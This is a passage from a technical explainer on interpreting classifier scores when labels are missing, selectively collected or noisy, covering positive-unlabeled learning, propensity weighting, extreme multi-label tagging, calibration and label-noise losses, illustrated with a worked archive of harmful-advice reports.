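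Their other test used documents, with 2,453 records from TCDB, a database of proteins that move substances across cell membranes, as marked positives and 4,906 records from the general protein database SwissProt as unmarked. Earlier manual work had found 348 positives among the unmarked records, so the correct c was 2,453 / 2,801 = 0.876. Their estimates from ten different splits of the data were all within 0.15% of that value. Dividing the scores by the estimated c gave a classifier that classified 95.0% of the records correctly. Retraining with the weights described above raised this to 95.7%, and training on the complete labels gave 96.0%.

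The estimate of c is closer to the true value than it should be, given that the classifier with the divided scores still got 5% of the records wrong. If its probabilities had been calibrated and the marked records had been a random sample of the positives, that error rate would mean that the positives had an average true probability of at most 0.93, and the estimate of c would have been 0.82 or lower. At least one of those conditions must have failed in a way that raised the estimate. Perhaps the marked records, which came from a separate database, were easier to recognise than the positives hidden among the unmarked ones. Whatever the reason, the test is weak evidence that the average would work on an archive full of ambiguous reports.

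### Why the data alone cannot settle c

A better formula would not solve the problem, because quite different archives produce the same recorded labels:

| Label frequency | True probabilities of the three kinds | Number of positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.022, 0.33, 1.00 | 2,133 |
| 0.40 | 0.02, 0.30, 0.90 | 1,920 |
| 0.80 | 0.01, 0.15, 0.45 | 960 |
| 1.00 | 0.008, 0.12, 0.36 | 768 |

In every row, the labellers mark 0.8% of reports of the first kind, 12% of the second and 36% of the third. Even with millions of reports, an analyst who saw only the texts and the marks could not tell whether harmful advice is common and the labellers miss much of it, or it is rare and they mark most of it. She could conclude only that c lies between the highest correct score and 1.

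To get a single number, she has to assume something about the texts. Bekker and Davis list four assumptions that researchers have used. The strongest is that positives and negatives do not overlap. Two weaker ones require only that some identifiable group of texts be purely positive. The weakest, called irreducibility, is that the distribution of negatives is not a mixture that includes the distribution of positives. The archive violates even this one, since all three kinds of report include negatives, with 100 among the fairly plain ones.

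Most methods deal with the uncertainty by choosing the smallest c that fits the data, which gives the largest number of positives. One that Bekker and Davis describe uses a decision tree to search for the group of texts with the highest share of marks. In the archive it would find the fairly plain reports and estimate c at 0.36. *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* presents another method, which compares the distributions of scores among marked and unmarked texts. The algorithm assumes that hidden positives have the same distribution of scores as the marked ones, and increases their assumed number until, at some score, they would account for all the unmarked texts. In a simulation where 10% of the unmarked items were positive, it estimated 10.7%. In the archive it would estimate 14.8% instead of the correct 12.5%, and the total would again be 2,133 positives. According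 to the same paper, researchers in this area have rarely studied how to obtain calibrated probabilities.

Bekker and Davis consider it an open question which of these methods to use, because most comparisons use data from which the researchers themselves removed labels at random. Removing labels this way guarantees that the assumption about how examples were labelled holds.

An audit is a safer way to estimate c. Because all the marks are correct, c is the share of texts with a mark divided by the prevalence, here 0.0768 / 0.192 = 0.40. The share of marked texts can be counted directly, so only the prevalence has to be estimated. If an auditor relabels 500 random reports and finds 96 positives, the 95% interval for the prevalence runs from 16.0% to 22.9%, which puts c between 0.34 and 0.48. (Counting how many of the 96 had marks would give a wider interval, 0.30 to 0.50.) The corrected score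 of an ambiguous report is then between 0.25 and 0.36. This range is still wide, but it does not depend on any assumption about how the classes overlap.

The division also presupposes that the marked and unmarked texts came from one collection. Engineers often put a training set together differently, by adding a file of known positives to a sample of ordinary texts. Imagine that they add 1,000 randomly chosen harmful-advice reports from elsewhere to the 10,000 in the archive, and treat all 10,000 as negatives. The share of positives marked in the combined set is 1,000 / 2,920 = 0.34, and an ambiguous report gets a score of 0.135. Dividing gives 0.39 instead of 0.30, because the result describes the combined set, where the extra positives have made harmful advice more common. The formula for the original archive is

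p(x) = prevalence × (unmarked texts / added positives) × q(x) / (1 − q(x)),

which gives 0.192 × 10 × 0.156 = 0.30. It requires the prevalence, and Elkan and Noto point out that data of this kind cannot supply it. Their protein records were also of this kind.

### When every tag has its own label frequency

Labellers are bound to miss positives when there are very many categories. Wikipedia has about 500,000. In *On Missing Labels, Long-tails and Propensities in Extreme Multi-label Classification* (2022), Schultheis, Wydmuch and colleagues calculate that a person spending one second on each would need almost six days per article. In *Extreme Multi-label Loss Functions for Recommendation, Tagging, Ranking & Other Missing Label Applications* (2016), Jain, Prabhu and Varma give the example of the article on the *Divine Comedy*, which editors had given 15 tags, including "Epic poems in Italian",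 but not "Dante Alighieri" or "Allegory".

Editors remember some tags more often than others, so each tag j has its own label frequency, which this literature calls its propensity. As Wydmuch, Babbar and colleagues (2021), in *Propensity-scored Probabilistic Label Trees*, set out, the earlier formula then holds for each tag separately:

qⱼ(x) = cⱼ × pⱼ(x).

The scores for one tag still rank texts correctly, but the scores for different tags no longer reliably rank the tags for one text. Suppose an article scores 0.30 for a tag that editors apply to 90% of the articles it fits, and 0.15 for a tag that they apply to 20%. The true probabilities are 0.33 and 0.75, so the tag with half the score is more than twice as likely to be right. For the same reason, a single cut-off for all tags will mostly suppress the tags that editors tend to forget.

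Wydmuch and colleagues tried dividing each score by an assumed cⱼ before choosing the best tags. On a set of Wikipedia articles with 31,000 possible tags, the division lowered the share of articles whose top choice was a recorded tag from 85.5% to 74.1%. It raised a second measure, which gives more credit for tags with a low cⱼ, from 12.8% to 21.8%. On a larger Wikipedia collection, it raised the second measure from 26.3% to 34.1% without lowering the first. Both measures rely on the recorded tags, and the second uses the same assumed cⱼ values as the correction, so neither can show whether the new choices were better.

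### Estimating a tag's label frequency from its popularity

The assumed frequencies came from a formula by Jain and colleagues. If N is the number of texts in the collection and Nⱼ the number recorded with tag j,

cⱼ = 1 / (1 + C × (Nⱼ + B)^(−A)), where C = (ln N − 1) × (B + 1)^A.

The constants A and B depend on the collection. In the formula, cⱼ rises along an S-shaped curve with the logarithm of the tag's count, so editors are supposedly most likely to forget rare tags. In a collection of 10,000 texts with A = 0.55 and B = 1.5, cⱼ is 0.11 for a tag recorded once and 0.22 for a tag recorded ten times.

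Jain and colleagues used Wikipedia's category hierarchy to find A and B for Wikipedia. They assumed that an article with a narrow tag such as "1300 in Italy" should also have the broader tag "14th century in Italy". They counted 10 articles with the broader tag and 45 with only a narrower one, so they estimated the broader tag's label frequency as 10 / 55 = 0.18. They did this for every tag with more than four narrower ones, averaged the results over groups of similarly common tags, and fitted the curve, which gave A = 0.5 and B = 0.4. For Amazon product recommendations, where the "tags" are other products, they compared what customers bought with what they had viewed, and got A = 0.6 and B = 2.6. They recommend the averages, A = 0.55 and B = 1.5, for datasets that lack this kind of information.

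Editors plausibly forget rare tags more often, and DocRED's annotators likewise missed a larger share of the less common relation types. But a general tendency is not enough to correct individual scores, and Schultheis and colleagues raise several objections to the formula.

One problem is that the formula's result changes with the size of the collection, even when the labelling is no more or less complete. Harmful advice has 768 marks among the archive's 10,000 texts, for which the default constants give 0.74. If 100 copies of the archive are pasted into one file, the formula gives 0.96, although the labellers have overlooked the same share of positives. With enough copies, the result approaches 1. A and B therefore cannot describe how people label, and there is little reason to reuse their values for another collection.

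The evidence for the constants is also limited. When Schultheis and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia procedure, only about 40,000 of the 500,000 tags had enough narrower tags to be included, and about 300,000 had none. The included tags were scattered widely around the curve, so a tag's popularity is a poor guide to its label frequency. The hierarchy also reveals only one kind of omission, and would not show that "Allegory" is missing from the *Divine Comedy*. It may also overcount omissions if editors deliberately file an article under the narrowest category that fits.

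Their strongest objection is that the frequencies lead to impossible results. Jain and colleagues use them to estimate precision, the share of predicted tags that are correct, from incomplete labels. Each predicted tag that appears in the recorded labels counts as 1 / cⱼ correct tags, to make up for correct tags that editors left out. If the frequencies are right, the average of these counts over all predicted tags is the true precision. But for Jain and colleagues' own classifier, the estimated precision of the top tag was 197% on a Wikipedia collection and 326% on an Amazon one. Jain and colleagues had noticed that values could exceed 100%, and divided by the highest value any classifier could have achieved. The resulting figures, 31% and 30%, look plausible but no longer estimate precision.

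The estimate can reach 326% only if the assumed frequencies were too low by a factor of more than three, on average, for the tags that the classifier predicted correctly. The formula may give values that are too low for those tags. Or editors may be more likely to apply a tag to the texts where the classifier predicts it, for example "Italy" to an article with "Italy" in its title. In that case, no single frequency per tag is right.

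Rough label frequencies may still be worth using if the aim is to rank tags. Jain and colleagues removed tags from a collection of legal documents according to a known curve, trained on the remaining tags, and tested on the complete set. Training with the wrong curve could still give better rankings than training with no correction. They also report that their method raised the click rate on Bing's search advertisements by more than 5%. Schultheis and colleagues found something similar in a set of user ratings. Some users had rated randomly chosen items, so the label frequencies could be estimated directly. The top recommendation was right 60.8% of the time without any correction, 66.0% with the default formula and 73.7% with the directly estimated frequencies.

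Errors in the estimated label frequency matter more for probabilities than for rankings, since an estimate half as large as it should be doubles every corrected score. Schultheis and colleagues recommend collecting at least a small set of unbiased labels, which means auditing each tag as in the archive. This is feasible for common tags, but in the Wikipedia data that Jain and colleagues used, 246,201 tags occur fewer than five times each, and a random sample of articles would contain almost no examples of any particular one. There may be no defensible way to convert scores for such tags into the probability that the tag applies, so it is better to read them as the chance that an editor would have added the tag.

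### Calibration with very many tags

The scores of these classifiers can be far off even as estimates of what editors would do. In *Labels in Extremes*, Ullah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested nine models on seven collections with between 4,000 and 1.7 million tags. As with any rare category, ordinary ECE can be misleading here because the many scores close to zero hide the errors in the rest. For the Renee model on European legal documents, the error was 0.05 percentage points over all tags but 9.25 over the five highest-scoring tags for each text. The paper therefore reports the error for the top tags only.

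Measured this way, the results varied a great deal:

| Model | Type | Legal documents (4,000 tags) | Amazon products (13,000 tags) | Amazon products (670,000 tags) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiSMEC | Linear | 32.9 | 58.4 | 17.8 |
| PLT | Tree of tags | 9.7 | 4.6 | 19.7 |
| LightXML | Transformer | 13.3 | 4.2 | 12.9 |
| Renee | Transformer | 9.3 | 3.6 | 14.9 |

The numbers are calibration errors in percentage points over the top five tags. DiSMEC does not produce probabilities, so Ullah and colleagues mapped its raw scores to the range from 0 to 1, which explains at least some of its error. Linear and tree-based models generally gave scores that were too low, while transformers, the type of network behind current language models, gave scores that were too extreme, especially on the larger collections. Renee's error tended to grow with the number of tags. The collection with 13,000 tags is an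 exception, probably because it has about 450 training texts per tag, compared with 21 for the legal documents and 4 for the largest collection in the table.

Choosing the top tags can itself create errors. Ullah and colleagues give an example in which one tag scores 0.7 on each of two texts. Its true probabilities are 0.8 for the first text and 0.6 for the second, so the score is right on average. But another tag scores 0.9 on the first text, so the tag scoring 0.7 ranks first only on the second text, where its score is too high.

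Isotonic regression removed nearly all the measured error. It reduced the error over the top five tags to less than one percentage point for every model in the table, and to about 0.05 points on the largest of these collections. Platt scaling left between 2 and 8 points there. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores, so the choice of tags stays essentially the same. It takes only a few minutes to fit.

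All these measurements used the recorded labels, and Ullah and colleagues made no allowance for missing tags. They fitted the correction by cross-validation on the test collection, so the labels used to fit each correction had the same gaps as the labels used to evaluate it. The near-zero errors therefore mean that the corrected scores match q(x), not p(x), and some of the apparent overconfidence may come from correct tags that the editors left out.

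The correction also treats all tags alike. Suppose two tags each score 0.30 on 1,000 texts and each have 300 recorded positives, but editors applied the first tag to 90% of the texts it fits and the second to only 30%. Both tags pass a calibration check, and isotonic regression doesn't change either score. Yet the true probability that the tag fits is about 0.33 for the first and 1 for the second.

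## Reading scores when the labelled texts were not a random sample

Correcting scores with a single label frequency per category keeps the texts in the same order, but it assumes that labellers were equally likely to mark every positive text. Usually somebody had to find the positives first, through a keyword search, users' complaints or an older classifier, and each of these finds some positives much more easily than others. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which contain a diagnosis only if the patient saw a doctor. Whether patients see a doctor depends on how severe their symptoms are and on their social and economic situation.

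### A keyword search can reverse the ranking

The labelling propensity, e(x), is the chance that a labeller marked a positive text like x. It takes the place of the constant c in the earlier formula:

q(x) = e(x) × p(x).

Suppose that the organisation searched its archive for the word "dangerous" and that its labellers spent most of their time on the results. For simplicity, assume that all the ambiguous reports contain the word and none of the others do. People with a plain case may just quote the advice, such as "It told me to stop taking my insulin". The labellers marked 80% of the positives that contain the word and 10% of the positives that don't.

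| Kind of report | Number | True probability | Propensity | Marked reports | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly about something else | 6,000 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 12 | 0.002 |
| Ambiguous | 3,000 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 720 | 0.24 |
| Fairly plain | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 90 | 0.09 |

A fairly plain report is three times as likely to be positive as an ambiguous one but gets less than half the score. Someone who reads the reports from the highest score down reads all 3,000 ambiguous ones, 2,100 of them negative, before reaching the first fairly plain one.

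The scores rank two texts in the wrong order when the text with the lower true probability has the higher propensity, and the propensities differ by a larger factor than the true probabilities. In this example, the propensities differ by a factor of eight and the true probabilities by a factor of three. If the only bias is that labellers notice obvious positives more often than doubtful ones, the ranking stays correct, but the scores of doubtful texts fall further below their true probabilities than the scores of obvious ones.

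Testing on held-out labels from the same search will not reveal the reversal. An engineer who used those labels to choose between this classifier and one that ranked the texts in the correct order would pick the wrong one. Against the true labels, this classifier's area under the ROC curve is 0.77, compared with 0.89 for the correct order. Against the recorded labels, it is 0.85, compared with only 0.79 for the correct order.

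Dividing by the overall label frequency, c, doesn't help either. The labellers marked 822 of the 1,920 positives, so c is 0.43, and the corrected scores are 0.56 for the ambiguous reports and 0.21 for the plain ones. Summed over all the reports, these scores come to exactly 1,920, so checking the total would not reveal the error.

### Why the marks cannot separate propensity from probability

When c is constant, one number is missing. When the propensity varies, one number is missing for every kind of text, and each of these archives would produce the scores in the table above:

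| How the labellers worked | True probabilities of the three kinds | Number of positives |
|---|---|---|
| They marked 80% of positives with the keyword and 10% of the others | 0.02, 0.30, 0.90 | 1,920 |
| They marked 25% of all positives | 0.008, 0.96, 0.36 | 3,288 |
| They marked every positive | 0.002, 0.24, 0.09 | 822 |

We cannot even tell from the marks whether ambiguous or plain reports are more likely to be positive. We can tell only that each true probability lies between the recorded probability and 1. As with a constant c, every remedy requires information or an assumption beyond the marks.

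### Weighting by a known propensity

Bekker and colleagues study "selected at random" labelling. Despite the name, labellers may choose which positives to label based on anything in the text, as long as two positives with the same text are equally likely to be labelled. The assumption fails if labellers also relied on information the classifier does not have, such as a phone call from the person who sent the report.

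A user who knows the propensities can divide each score by e(x), which gives 0.24 / 0.8 = 0.30 and 0.09 / 0.1 = 0.90. Bekker and colleagues instead build the correction into training. They treat a marked text with propensity e as representing 1/e positives, of which 1/e − 1 went unmarked. They therefore include it in the training data twice, once as a positive with weight 1/e and once as a negative with weight 1 − 1/e, which is below zero.

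For the plain reports, the 90 marked texts count as 90 × 10 = 900 positives. They also count as 90 × (1 − 10) = −810 negatives, which cancels the 810 positives among the 910 unmarked plain reports and leaves 100 negatives. Log loss is then lowest at a score of 900 / 1,000 = 0.90.

An organisation may know its propensities if it followed a fixed rule. For example, they are 0.8 and 0.1 if it sent its labellers a random 80% of the reports with the keyword and a random 10% of the rest, and the labellers recognised every positive they read. If it also kept a list of the reports they read, it can train on those alone, because the unlabelled ones among them are real negatives. When a propensity is small, a small error in it can change the corrected score a lot. If somebody takes 0.1 to be 0.2, the corrected score of a plain report falls to 0.45. If they take it to be 0.05, the score rises to 1.8,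 which can't be a probability.

### Estimating an unknown propensity

*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) assumes that the propensity depends only on a few known features of the text, such as whether it contains a certain word. Among texts that share those features the propensity is constant, so the problem splits into several smaller ones, each with its own label frequency. Each group must also contain some texts that could only be positive. The paper's example is recognising commercial web pages, where any page with a "buy" button is commercial, whatever else the labeller looked at.

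The archive does not meet this last condition. The highest score is 0.24 among the reports with the keyword and 0.09 among the others. If the analyst treats these as the two propensities, every ambiguous and every plain report gets a probability of 1, and the archive appears to contain about 4,130 positives.

Their method, SAR-EM, fits two models in alternation, one for p(x) and one for e(x). It first estimates how likely each unmarked text is to be a missed positive, using

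p(x)(1 − e(x)) / (1 − p(x)e(x)),

which is 0.81 / 0.91 = 0.89 for a plain report with the correct values. It then refits both models with these estimates as weights, and repeats the two steps until the propensities settle. Because the data would also fit perfectly if the labellers had missed nothing, the method multiplies the estimated propensities by 0.9 in each round, which pushes it towards finding more positives.

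Bekker and Davis tested it on newsgroup posts about computers, recreation, science and general debate, pairing the topics to make 12 yes-or-no tasks. They hid some of the positive labels according to which of three common words a post contained. A positive with all three words kept its label with probability 0.73, and one with none of them with probability 0.125. They judged the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are positive with the share of positives flagged. These are the averages over the 12 tasks:

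| Training method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| All labels available | 0.74 |
| Known propensities | 0.69 |
| Propensities estimated by SAR-EM | 0.69 |
| One label frequency for all positives | 0.60 |
| A separate model for each combination of the three words | 0.38 |

Estimating the propensities worked as well as knowing them, but the researchers had given the method the three words that affected which texts were labelled. Someone who inherits an archive may not know what the labellers searched for. F1 also depends only on which texts the classifier flags, so the result is weak evidence about the probabilities.

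Bekker and colleagues did measure the probabilities, on eight datasets that again included newsgroup posts. This time the labelling depended on artificial features they had added to the data, not on the words. The classifier's squared error was almost always lower with estimated propensities than with a single label frequency. Treating all blanks as negatives sometimes beat the single label frequency too, because a method designed to find the right number of positives can pick the wrong texts. The estimated propensities had a mean squared error below 0.1 on all but one dataset, and often close to zero. But an error of 0.1 would mean that a typical estimate was off by about 0.3, which is a lot when the correct values lie between 0.2 and 0.8.

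Other researchers restrict how the propensity may vary. Teisseyre, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, make a new assumption about how labellers select positives, and show that it is more general than several common ones. They report better predictions and shorter running times than earlier methods, but these results do not establish whether the scores are accurate probabilities. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, still classify this as a method that assumes a restricted form for the propensity, and warn that such methods do much worse when the assumption is false.

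Kumagai and colleagues require a confidence value for each marked text instead of assuming a form. This value is an estimate of p(x), such as the share of annotators who called the text positive. Dividing q(x) by it gives the propensity, e(x). If a marked plain report has a confidence value of 0.90 and the classifier scores it 0.09, then e(x) is 0.1. The method uses the propensity to give rarely marked kinds of positive more weight when it learns to rank.

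The best possible ranking stays the same as long as the confidence values are in the right order, so systematic overconfidence does not harm the ranking. It does distort the probabilities, because if a confidence value is twice as high as it should be, the estimated propensity is half what it should be, and dividing a score by that propensity gives twice the correct probability.

In the main experiments on images and tables, the method performed best or about as well as the best alternative on all six datasets. On handwritten digits, for example, the area under the ROC curve was 0.898, compared with 0.877 when the method ignored the confidence values. But those values came from a classifier trained on 10,000 fully labelled examples, and anyone with that many reliable labels could train on them directly. On two other image collections, where human annotators supplied the confidence values,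 the gain was at most 0.01.

*PUe*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), rescales the weights 1/e(x) so that they add up to 1. This cancels the error when all the estimated propensities are too low by the same factor, but the method requires the prevalence instead. On images, it improved on existing methods by about 1% to 5%, and by less when the selection was so skewed that some kinds of positive had hardly any labelled examples.

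### When the training set has a different share of positives

Selection can also change how common positives are. Engineers often balance a training set by keeping all the positives and an equal number of negatives, then use the classifier on a collection where positives are rare. Its scores will be too high there, but there is a simple way to correct them.

Odds make the calculation easier. A probability s corresponds to odds of s / (1 − s), so 0.9 means 9 to 1. If π is the share of positives in the training set, Bayes' rule gives

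s / (1 − s) = [π / (1 − π)] × [P(x | positive) / P(x | negative)].

The last factor compares how common texts like x are among positives and among negatives. If it is the same in the new collection, where the share of positives is π′, only the first factor changes:

new odds = s / (1 − s) × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

Suppose a classifier trained on a set with 50% positives gives a text a score of 0.9, and the new collection has 2% positives. The new odds are 9 × (0.02 / 0.98) / 1 = 0.184, which is a probability of 0.155. Counting gives the same result. Suppose 9% of positives and 1% of negatives look like this text, which gives 0.9 in a balanced set. Among 10,000 new texts, 200 are positive and 9,800 are negative, so 18 positives and 98 negatives look like it, and 18 / 116 is 0.155.

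| Score from the balanced set | Probability where 2% are positive |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.155 |
| 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.67 |

The correction adds the same constant to every logit (here −3.89), so it never changes the ranking. It needs an accurate estimate of the new prevalence, since a score of 0.9 becomes 0.08 if 1% of texts are positive and 0.27 if 4% are. If labellers missed positives before the engineers balanced the set, the corrected score still estimates the probability that a text would be labelled positive, rather than the probability that it is positive.

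Researchers sometimes overlook a change in the share of positives. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 methods for learning from marked positives and unlabelled examples. Several of these methods are designed for unlabelled data that is a random sample of all examples, but researchers often test them on what is left after the marked positives are removed. Removing a random 40% of the positives from the archive would lower its share of positives from 19.2% to 12.5%. Putting the marked examples back raised one method's accuracy on an image dataset from 80.2% to 85.9%. No method was best on every dataset, and none of the datasets contained text.

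### When the classes themselves look different

The odds correction assumes that positives look the same in both collections, and that negatives do too. This holds when negatives were deleted at random to balance a set, but not when positives were collected with a keyword search.

A training set might contain 900 positives that all came from the search for "dangerous" and 900 negatives drawn at random from the archive's true negatives. The classifier scores plain reports at 0 because none of the positives is a plain report. About 234 of the negatives are ambiguous, so ambiguous reports score 900 / 1,134 = 0.79. Applying the formula with the correct prevalence of 19.2% lowers this to 0.48, although the true probability is 0.30. Plain reports stay at 0, although their true probability is 0.90, because the formula multiplies the odds, which are 0.

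The corrected scores add up to about 1,430 positives, but the formula assumed 1,920. This is a warning sign, because the two totals would match if the scores were calibrated on the training set and the classes looked the same in both collections.

Weighting by propensity also fails on these reports, because there are no marked plain reports to weight. Kumagai and colleagues therefore require the propensity to be above zero for almost every positive. If the labellers never saw a certain kind of positive, someone has to find examples of it.

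### Comparing labelled and unlabelled texts

If the organisation knows which texts its labellers read, an analyst can compare them with the rest by length, source, date and vocabulary. She can also train a second classifier to tell the two groups apart. An area under the ROC curve close to 0.5 means that this classifier has found no difference. If the area is well above 0.5, the words the classifier relies on may show how the labelled texts were chosen.

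The comparison is harder when only the marked positives are known. Most unmarked texts are negative, so the marked positives should differ from them even if they are a random sample of all positives. They should be compared with all positives instead. Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024) propose a test for this in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*. Given the prevalence, it calculates the expected number of positives and adds the highest-scoring unmarked texts to the marked ones until the set reaches that size. It then repeatedly marks texts in this set at random and checks whether the texts that were really marked differ from the whole set more than the randomly marked ones do.

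Teisseyre and colleagues prove that the test limits false alarms when the assembled set contains exactly the true positives, which it would not in the archive. After the keyword search, all 1,098 added texts would be ambiguous reports. The test would correctly detect that the marks were not random, but 95% of the assembled set would be ambiguous, compared with 88% of the marked texts, so the labellers would seem to have neglected the ambiguous reports. The test would raise a false alarm if the labellers had marked 43% of all positives at random, because the assembled set would contain every plain report, including the 100 negative ones, and too few of the less obvious positives.

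*Identifying Labeling Mechanism in Positive–Unlabeled Learning under Unknown Class Prior*, by He, Liang and Liu (2026), removes the need to know the prevalence. The method builds several sets of likely positives, each with a limit on how many negatives it may contain, then tests them all and combines the results.

A random sample with fresh labels gives a more direct answer. In a sample of 500 reports from the archive, an auditor might find 45 positives with the keyword, of which 36 were already marked, and 51 without it, of which 5 were already marked. These labelling rates, 80% and 10%, are too far apart to be due to chance.

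But she should be careful about using these rates to correct the scores. The 95% interval for the lower rate runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the corrected score of a plain report could be anything from 0.43 to 1. If she can recognise the plain reports as a group, estimating their probability directly is better. With 45 positives among the 50 plain reports in the sample, the 95% interval for that probability is 0.79 to 0.96.

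### Auditing the low-scoring texts

People who work from the top of the list will not see the positives that the labellers' search missed, so the auditor also has to label a random sample from the bottom.

Suppose the organisation scores another category in the archive, such as reports of privacy violations. It reads the 1,000 highest-scoring reports, finds 700 positives, and ignores the other 9,000. An auditor then labels 300 of the 9,000 at random and finds 6 positives. That is 2%, which implies about 180 missed positives, with a 95% interval of roughly 80 to 390. The organisation has therefore found about 80% of the positives, though the share could be as low as 64% or as high as 89%.

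The sample can also be used to check the scores. If the 9,000 reports have an average score of 0.005, the classifier predicts 45 positives among them. Even the lower end of the interval is well above 45, so these scores are too low on average.

She should sample from the whole low-scoring region, not just the borderline cases just below the cut-off. In the keyword example, plain reports that the search missed would score 0, along with thousands of irrelevant ones. If she suspects that the search missed a certain source, language or topic, she can sample it more heavily and weight the results to correct for this.

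The six missed reports are worth reading closely. If they have something in common, such as a product that nobody had complained about before the labelling, a targeted search will probably find more. The organisation can add those to the training data, but they won't be a random sample either, so it needs to check the retrained classifier's scores against another random sample.

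## Reading scores when some labels are wrong

When labellers only overlook positives, every positive label is correct. Many labellers also make the opposite mistake and mark texts as positive when they do not belong in the category, because they misread a text or apply the definition too broadly. The scores are still fairly easy to interpret if the noise is class-conditional, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on the true label.

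### How errors in both directions change the score

A text can get a positive recorded label in two ways. Either it is truly positive and a labeller marked it, which has probability b × p(x), or it is truly negative and a labeller marked it by mistake, which has probability a × (1 − p(x)). The recorded probability is the sum of the two:

q(x) = a + (b − a) × p(x).

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues derive this formula in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013) and note that missing labels are a special case. With a = 0 and b = c, the formula becomes q(x) = c × p(x).

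Suppose the archive's labellers mark 80% of the true positives and, by mistake, 5% of the true negatives. Then a = 0.05, b = 0.80 and q(x) = 0.05 + 0.75 p(x).

| Kind of report | Number | True probability | Recorded positives | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly about something else | 6,000 | 0.02 | 390 | 0.065 |
| Ambiguous | 3,000 | 0.30 | 825 | 0.275 |
| Fairly plain | 1,000 | 0.90 | 725 | 0.725 |

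These scores match the recorded labels exactly, so their ECE against those labels is zero. Their ECE against the true labels is 0.6 × 0.045 + 0.3 × 0.025 + 0.1 × 0.175 = 0.052.

Adding up the scores would not reveal the problem. The labellers missed 384 positives and marked 404 negatives as positive, so the scores add up to 1,940, which is close to the actual number of positives, 1,920.

Missing labels lower every score, but errors in both directions pull scores towards a / (1 − b + a), which is 0.20 here. Scores are too high for texts whose true probability is below this point and too low for those above it. Correct scores always lie between a and b, so a report that is certainly harmful advice scores 0.80 and one that certainly isn't scores 0.05. The relative error is largest for texts with low true probabilities. The reports about something else get scores more than three times their true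 probability, and only 96 of their 390 positive labels are right.

### More than two classes

With K classes, suppose that labellers choose a wrong class with probability ω and that their errors spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes. Olmin and Lindsten show that the recorded probability of class k is then

qₖ(x) = (1 − ωK / (K − 1)) × pₖ(x) + ω / (K − 1).

With four classes and 20% of labels flipped, this is 0.733 × pₖ(x) + 0.067:

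| Class | True probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 0.763 |
| Second | 0.03 | 0.089 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.081 |
| Fourth | 0.00 | 0.067 |

The formula still holds when labellers make more mistakes on some texts than on others, as long as the mistakes on each text are spread evenly across the wrong labels and its ω stays below (K − 1) / K, the error rate of random guessing.

### Why accuracy hides the damage

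The formula multiplies every class's probability by the same positive number and adds the same constant, so it never changes how the classes rank for a given text. A classifier that has learned the recorded probabilities perfectly therefore picks the same class as one that has learned the true probabilities, and is just as accurate on correct test labels.

However, Olmin and Lindsten prove that its scores are not calibrated to the true labels. Label errors lower the score of the most probable class on every text they affect, unless all the classes are equally likely. In the example, the top class is right for 95% of such texts but scores 0.763. If the test labels contain the same errors, they agree with the top class only 76.3% of the time, so the classifier looks perfectly calibrated but less accurate than it is.

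A small experiment by Olmin and Lindsten fits this account. Flipping 20% of the labels made the scores less certain but barely changed accuracy. They used 5,000 points arranged in rings and stopped training early to keep the network from memorising the wrong labels. Where the classes don't overlap, the formula predicts scores of about 0.2 and 0.8 instead of 0 and 1. Olmin and Lindsten plotted the scores but did not measure the calibration error, so the experiment is more an illustration of the formula than a test of it.

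The theory assumes unlimited training data and a model flexible enough to represent any pattern of probabilities. A real classifier has neither, and it can memorise wrong labels, which may push its scores back towards 0 and 1.

### Why robust losses do not help

Some researchers try to handle wrong labels by changing the loss. They call a loss robust if the classifier that minimises it on correct labels also minimises it on faulty ones. Researchers are still designing such losses, for example in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026).

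Absolute error is a simple example. A score of s costs 1 − s if the label is positive and s if it is negative, so the two costs always add up to 1. If labellers flip each label with probability ω, a text whose cost would have been L has an average cost of

(1 − ω) × L + ω × (1 − L) = ω + (1 − 2ω) × L.

For any ω below 0.5, whatever minimises L also minimises this. But absolute error pushes scores to 0 or 1, so a classifier trained with it would give the archive's three kinds of report scores of 0, 0 and 1, with or without the labelling errors. Its ECE against the truth is 0.112, more than twice that of the classifier trained with log loss on the faulty labels.

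Olmin and Lindsten prove that no robust loss is strictly proper, because the minimum of a strictly proper loss has to move from p(x), the class probabilities under correct labels, to q(x), the probabilities under faulty ones, when the labels become faulty. They also prove that the best-known family of robust losses, those whose values over all the classes add up to a constant, cannot even guarantee calibrated scores.

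Robust losses do not reliably prevent memorisation either. Olmin and Lindsten trained networks on pictures of handwritten digits after flipping up to half of the labels. With log loss, the networks learned nearly all the wrong labels within 500 passes through the data, and their accuracy on correct test labels fell. With absolute error and random starting weights, test accuracy stayed high. But networks trained on absolute error from the weights that log loss had produced also memorised wrong labels, and they reached a lower training loss than those started from random weights. The randomly started networks had apparently avoided overfitting only because their training got stuck.

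### When the most probable class does change

Accuracy survives only because the errors are spread evenly. For a yes-or-no category this means that labellers are equally likely to get positives and negatives wrong, so that a = 1 − b. Otherwise a score of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of

(0.5 − a) / (b − a),

which is 0.60 in the archive. A report with a true probability of 0.55 would score 0.46, and a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would reject it. The correct threshold is the score of a text with a true probability of 0.5, which is (a + b) / 2, or 0.425.

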